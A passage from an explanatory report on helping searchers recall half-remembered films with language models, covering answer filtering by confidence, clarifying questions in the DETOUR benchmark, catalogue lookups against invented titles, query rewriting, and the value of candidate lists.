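A program can apply the threshold instead, using any of the confidence measures discussed earlier to decide which titles to hide.

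Moon tried this with adjusted P(True) scores. The program showed 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50% it scored better than the "I abstain" line for all 12 models, mainly because it showed many more answers. At 75% there was no clear difference. The adjustment used marked answers from the same set of questions, which is the most favourable case.

In TAPS (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues combine such a filter with the accuracy training mentioned in the previous section. They also tested the filter on unchanged models, and the next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with semantic entropy as the confidence measure.

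| Question set | Share of answers shown | Wrong among those shown |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 46% | 3% |
| TriviaQA | 60% | 9% |
| TriviaQA | 77% | 18% |
| PopQA | 19% | 27% |
| PopQA | 25% | 35% |
| PopQA | 41% | 52% |

The cutoff controls how many answers people see but doesn't guarantee that those answers are right. Many PopQA questions, like many half-remembered queries, are about obscure subjects. Even when the program hid four fifths of its answers to PopQA questions, more than a quarter of those it showed were wrong.

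At equal answer rates, the unchanged models with this filter made fewer errors on average than R-Tuning (24% against 29%) but more than TruthRL (31% against 27%). An outside filter can remove wrong answers but can't correct them. Training for accuracy before filtering reduced errors in 81 of 90 comparisons.

### What makes a question useful

A question back to the user can add information. Suppose a model has four equally likely candidates for a film, two with spoken dialogue and two silent. Either answer to "Did anyone speak?" leaves two films, which raises the chance of naming the right one from 25% to 50%. Asking "Was it in black and white?" doesn't help if all four films are in black and white.

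Asking "Was it *Duck Soup*?" also raises the chance to 50%. The searcher says yes a quarter of the time, and otherwise the model guesses among the three remaining films: 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. An even split does better once the model can ask a second question. It then identifies the film every time if each question halves the list, but only 75% of the time if each question names one film.

This assumes that the searcher answers correctly. If one in five searchers misremembers whether anyone spoke, each of the two films that match the answer has a 40% chance of being the right one and each of the others has a 10% chance, so the model shouldn't rule any of them out. A good question asks about something the searcher is likely to remember. People often add music to silent clips, so "Did anyone speak?" is safer than "Did the clip have sound?"

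A question that halves the list of candidates helps only if the target is on the list. When no candidate fits well, "What else happened in the clip?" is a better question, because the answer may lead the model to a new film.

### DETOUR and its memory agent

*DETOUR* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask useful questions. Its 1,011 prompts are half-remembered queries that are deliberately incomplete and sometimes deliberately wrong. The tested model can search the web and question a second model, the memory agent, which stands in for the searcher's memory. This agent is given a file with a further clue, usually a picture, and may report only what is in the file.

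In one example, the searcher is looking for a film with an actor who also played a man with memory loss in an action thriller. An attached picture shows the Universal Studios globe, and the memory agent has a picture of an astronaut. The thriller is *The Bourne Identity*, starring Matt Damon, and the target film is *The Martian*.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked "What movie did I watch?" and then for the actors, genre, title and plot. The memory agent could answer none of these, and the model eventually settled on *Apollo 13*. It would have done better to ask what the picture showed and combine that with the clue about the actor. GPT-5 made a similar mistake when looking for a website-building tool, asking the memory agent for a missing word instead of a description of the logo.

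The table gives accuracy on the text-only prompts.

| Model | With the memory agent | Without it | Questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 31% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 24% | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20% | 19% | 0.3 |

The researchers ran only Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full set, which adds images, audio and video to text, and its best accuracy was 36%. GPT-5 reached 60% on text and images, so 36% is a low estimate of what the best models of the time could do, and current models are probably better.

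Access to the memory agent clearly helped the models that used it. GPT-5's benefit is partly due to how the prompts were written, because the writers could check whether GPT-5 solved a prompt without the agent, and the researchers encouraged them to revise it if so. Most models also tended to give more wrong answers on prompts where they asked more questions. Li and colleagues blame repeated, unproductive questions, but harder prompts would also lead a model to ask more.

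DETOUR doesn't score abstention. The instructions require a final answer, and another model marks it right or wrong, so admitting failure scores no higher than a wrong guess such as *Apollo 13*. The test also leaves out the searcher's ability to recognise the target. A person asked "Was it *The Martian*?" could often say yes, but the memory agent would have to reply that a picture of an astronaut doesn't show the title.

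### What a catalogue lookup can remove

If a model answers *The Mule on the Tandem*, a program can look for the title in a film catalogue, find nothing and withhold the answer. The same check would pass *Duck Soup*, which is a real film but not the one the user is trying to remember.

In an earlier example, a model's best title had a 55% chance of being the target, a 30% chance of being another real film and a 15% chance of not existing. A perfect lookup would remove the invented titles, but only about 65% (55 / 85) of the remaining titles would be right. If a wrong real title loses 1 point and an invented one loses 3, the lookup raises the expected score from −0.20 to 0.25, which makes answering worthwhile.

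*DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* used a lookup of this kind on the titles that Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested. The lookup first tried to find an exact match among Wikipedia's titles, then an alternative name. If both failed, it dropped any part in brackets and tried again. On the 65% of queries where this run missed the target, every title that passed the lookup was a real Wikipedia title but the wrong answer.

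Dropping the part in brackets can also hide a mistake, because it may remove the year that distinguishes two films with the same title. A safer program would report a failed match instead of substituting the nearest title.

Another way to prevent invented titles is to have the model choose from a catalogue. In *Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval leveraging Large Language Models*, Bharadwaj, D Gama Rose and colleagues took 150 forum requests and, for each one, gave GPT-4 a numbered list of 100 films found by a search. GPT-4 ranked the numbers, so it could not make up a title. It then read a short description of each of its top ten films and scored them. The film it ranked first was right for 33% of the requests and a real but wrong film for the rest. For half of the requests, the list did not include the target film, but the prompt gave GPT-4 no way to say so.

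The descriptions made little difference. With the titles alone, the second step put the right film first for 31% of the requests. GPT-4 did better on films with more votes on IMDb, so its choices probably still relied on its training data about each film.

A full web search can also turn up pages that confirm the scene itself, but it doesn't always help much. On BLUR, agents with tools did only slightly better than the models they ran on, and some models rarely search even when their memory is wrong.

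### False details that enter before the search

A long, chatty request makes a poor search query, so some systems have a model rewrite it first. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a small Mistral model for this on the TREC 2025 queries. A keyword search put the target among its first 1,000 results for 49% of the original queries and 63% of the rewritten ones.

Their prompt tells the model not to add facts, but also to remove phrases such as "I think it was". A request that reads "I think the actor was Tom Hanks" can therefore become a search for Tom Hanks, which turns a guess into a firm requirement without adding a new name.

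The prompt also calls for specialist vocabulary, such as "anthology film", which helps if it is accurate but otherwise misleads. In a manual check of 100 rewrites, 63 contained specialist terms, but the researchers don't report how many of those terms correctly described the target. To take a made-up example, a model might rewrite the bicycle query as "silent Charlie Chaplin comedy, horse costume, bicycle escape", adding "silent" and turning "charlie chaplin sort of movie" into a film by Chaplin. Both changes would point the search away from *Another Fine Mess*.

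Bharadwaj and colleagues invited this kind of error more openly by prompting GPT-4 to split the request into short sentences and add words "that may resemble the movie title". With a keyword search, the target film then appeared in the top 100 for 27% of requests, up from 18%, but in first place for only 3%, down from 8%. These results are consistent with the extra words widening the search but also bringing in wrong films, though the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the splitting. Removing the searchers' hedged sentences made the results worse.

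Other evidence on rewriting is mixed. *Unsupervised Memorability Modeling from Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval Queries* (2025) cites earlier work in which model-written versions of tip-of-the-tongue queries did not retrieve well. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reported their largest gain on queries with misremembered details, where the number of items found rose from three to five, but their sample had only seven such queries. On five simple queries, the number found fell from four to three.

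Their system also used the rewritten query to reorder the results. A false detail added in the rewrite would then affect every later step, and no step would check the results against the original query. It would be safer to search with both versions and judge the candidates only against the original.

### When a list is better than one title

Before they tried the numbered list, Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4 for titles from memory. The model dates from late 2023, so its results are out of date, but they show what a list can add. When the prompt asked for a single title, GPT-4 was right for 15% of the 150 requests. When the prompt asked for 20, the first title was right for 18%, the target was in the top ten for 28%, and it was somewhere on the list for 32%. The researchers attributed the difference between 15% and 18% mostly to random variation in GPT-4's answers.

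Newer models don't always produce better lists. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, listed the target for 16% of what should be largely the same requests. The prompts differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models. On a third set, which included model-written queries, Gemini's lists contained the target 64% of the time.

A list is only useful if the searcher can pick out the right title. Let *q* be the chance that the target is on a list of *n* titles, *r* the chance that the searcher recognises it there, and *c* the cost of checking each title. If finding the film is worth 1 point and abstaining 0, the list is worth

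*rq* − *nc*

Showing the list is better than abstaining if *c* is below *rq* / *n*. It is better than showing only the first title if *c* is below *r*(*q* − *p*) / (*n* − 1), where *p* is the chance that the first title is right.

Suppose finding the film is worth half an hour of the searcher's time, and the searcher recognises it in 80% of cases. With GPT-4's figures, a list of ten titles is better than abstaining if each title takes less than about 40 seconds to check, and better than the first title alone if each takes less than about 15 seconds. The table gives the value of the first title and of both lists under three sets of assumptions.

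| Recognition and checking time | First title only | Ten titles | Twenty titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 9 seconds per title | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 40%, 9 seconds per title | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 80%, 36 seconds per title | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

A list of ten titles is best for a searcher who checks quickly and recognises the target well. If the searcher checks slowly or recognises the target poorly, a single labelled guess is better. When checking is slow, a list of 20 is worse than giving no answer.

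A title belongs on the list only if its chance of being the target is above *c* / *r*, which is about 0.6% in the first row. GPT-4's second to tenth titles averaged about a 1.1% chance each, and its last ten about 0.4%. The prompt required 20 titles, so the model had to include the last ten regardless of how plausible it rated them.

The calculation assumes that the searcher checks the whole list. Someone who stops after finding the target saves time, so it helps to put the most likely titles first and offer more only if none of them is right. The label should also include the chance that the target is on the list. An honest label for GPT-4's 20 titles would have included a warning that the film was probably not among them.

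### When recognition fails

Searchers can overlook the right title or accept a wrong one. Nobody appears to have measured how often they miss the target on a list from a language model. TREC's assessors confirmed their targets, but Arguello and colleagues showed them the full Wikipedia page, which helps much more than a bare title.

False recognition becomes more likely as the list grows. Suppose a searcher mistakes any given wrong title for the target 1% of the time. On a list of 20 wrong titles, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. GPT-4's lists lacked the target 68% of the time, so the searcher would pick a wrong film from about 12% of all lists. They would pick the right one from 26%, if they recognize the target 80% of the time when it is listed. If they saw only the first title, the figures would be about 1% and 14%.

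A year and a line of plot beside each title would help the searcher avoid both mistakes. The plot line should come from the catalogue, because a model may misdescribe a film in a way that fits the query.

For a searcher who never knew the title, a still from each film would be more useful.
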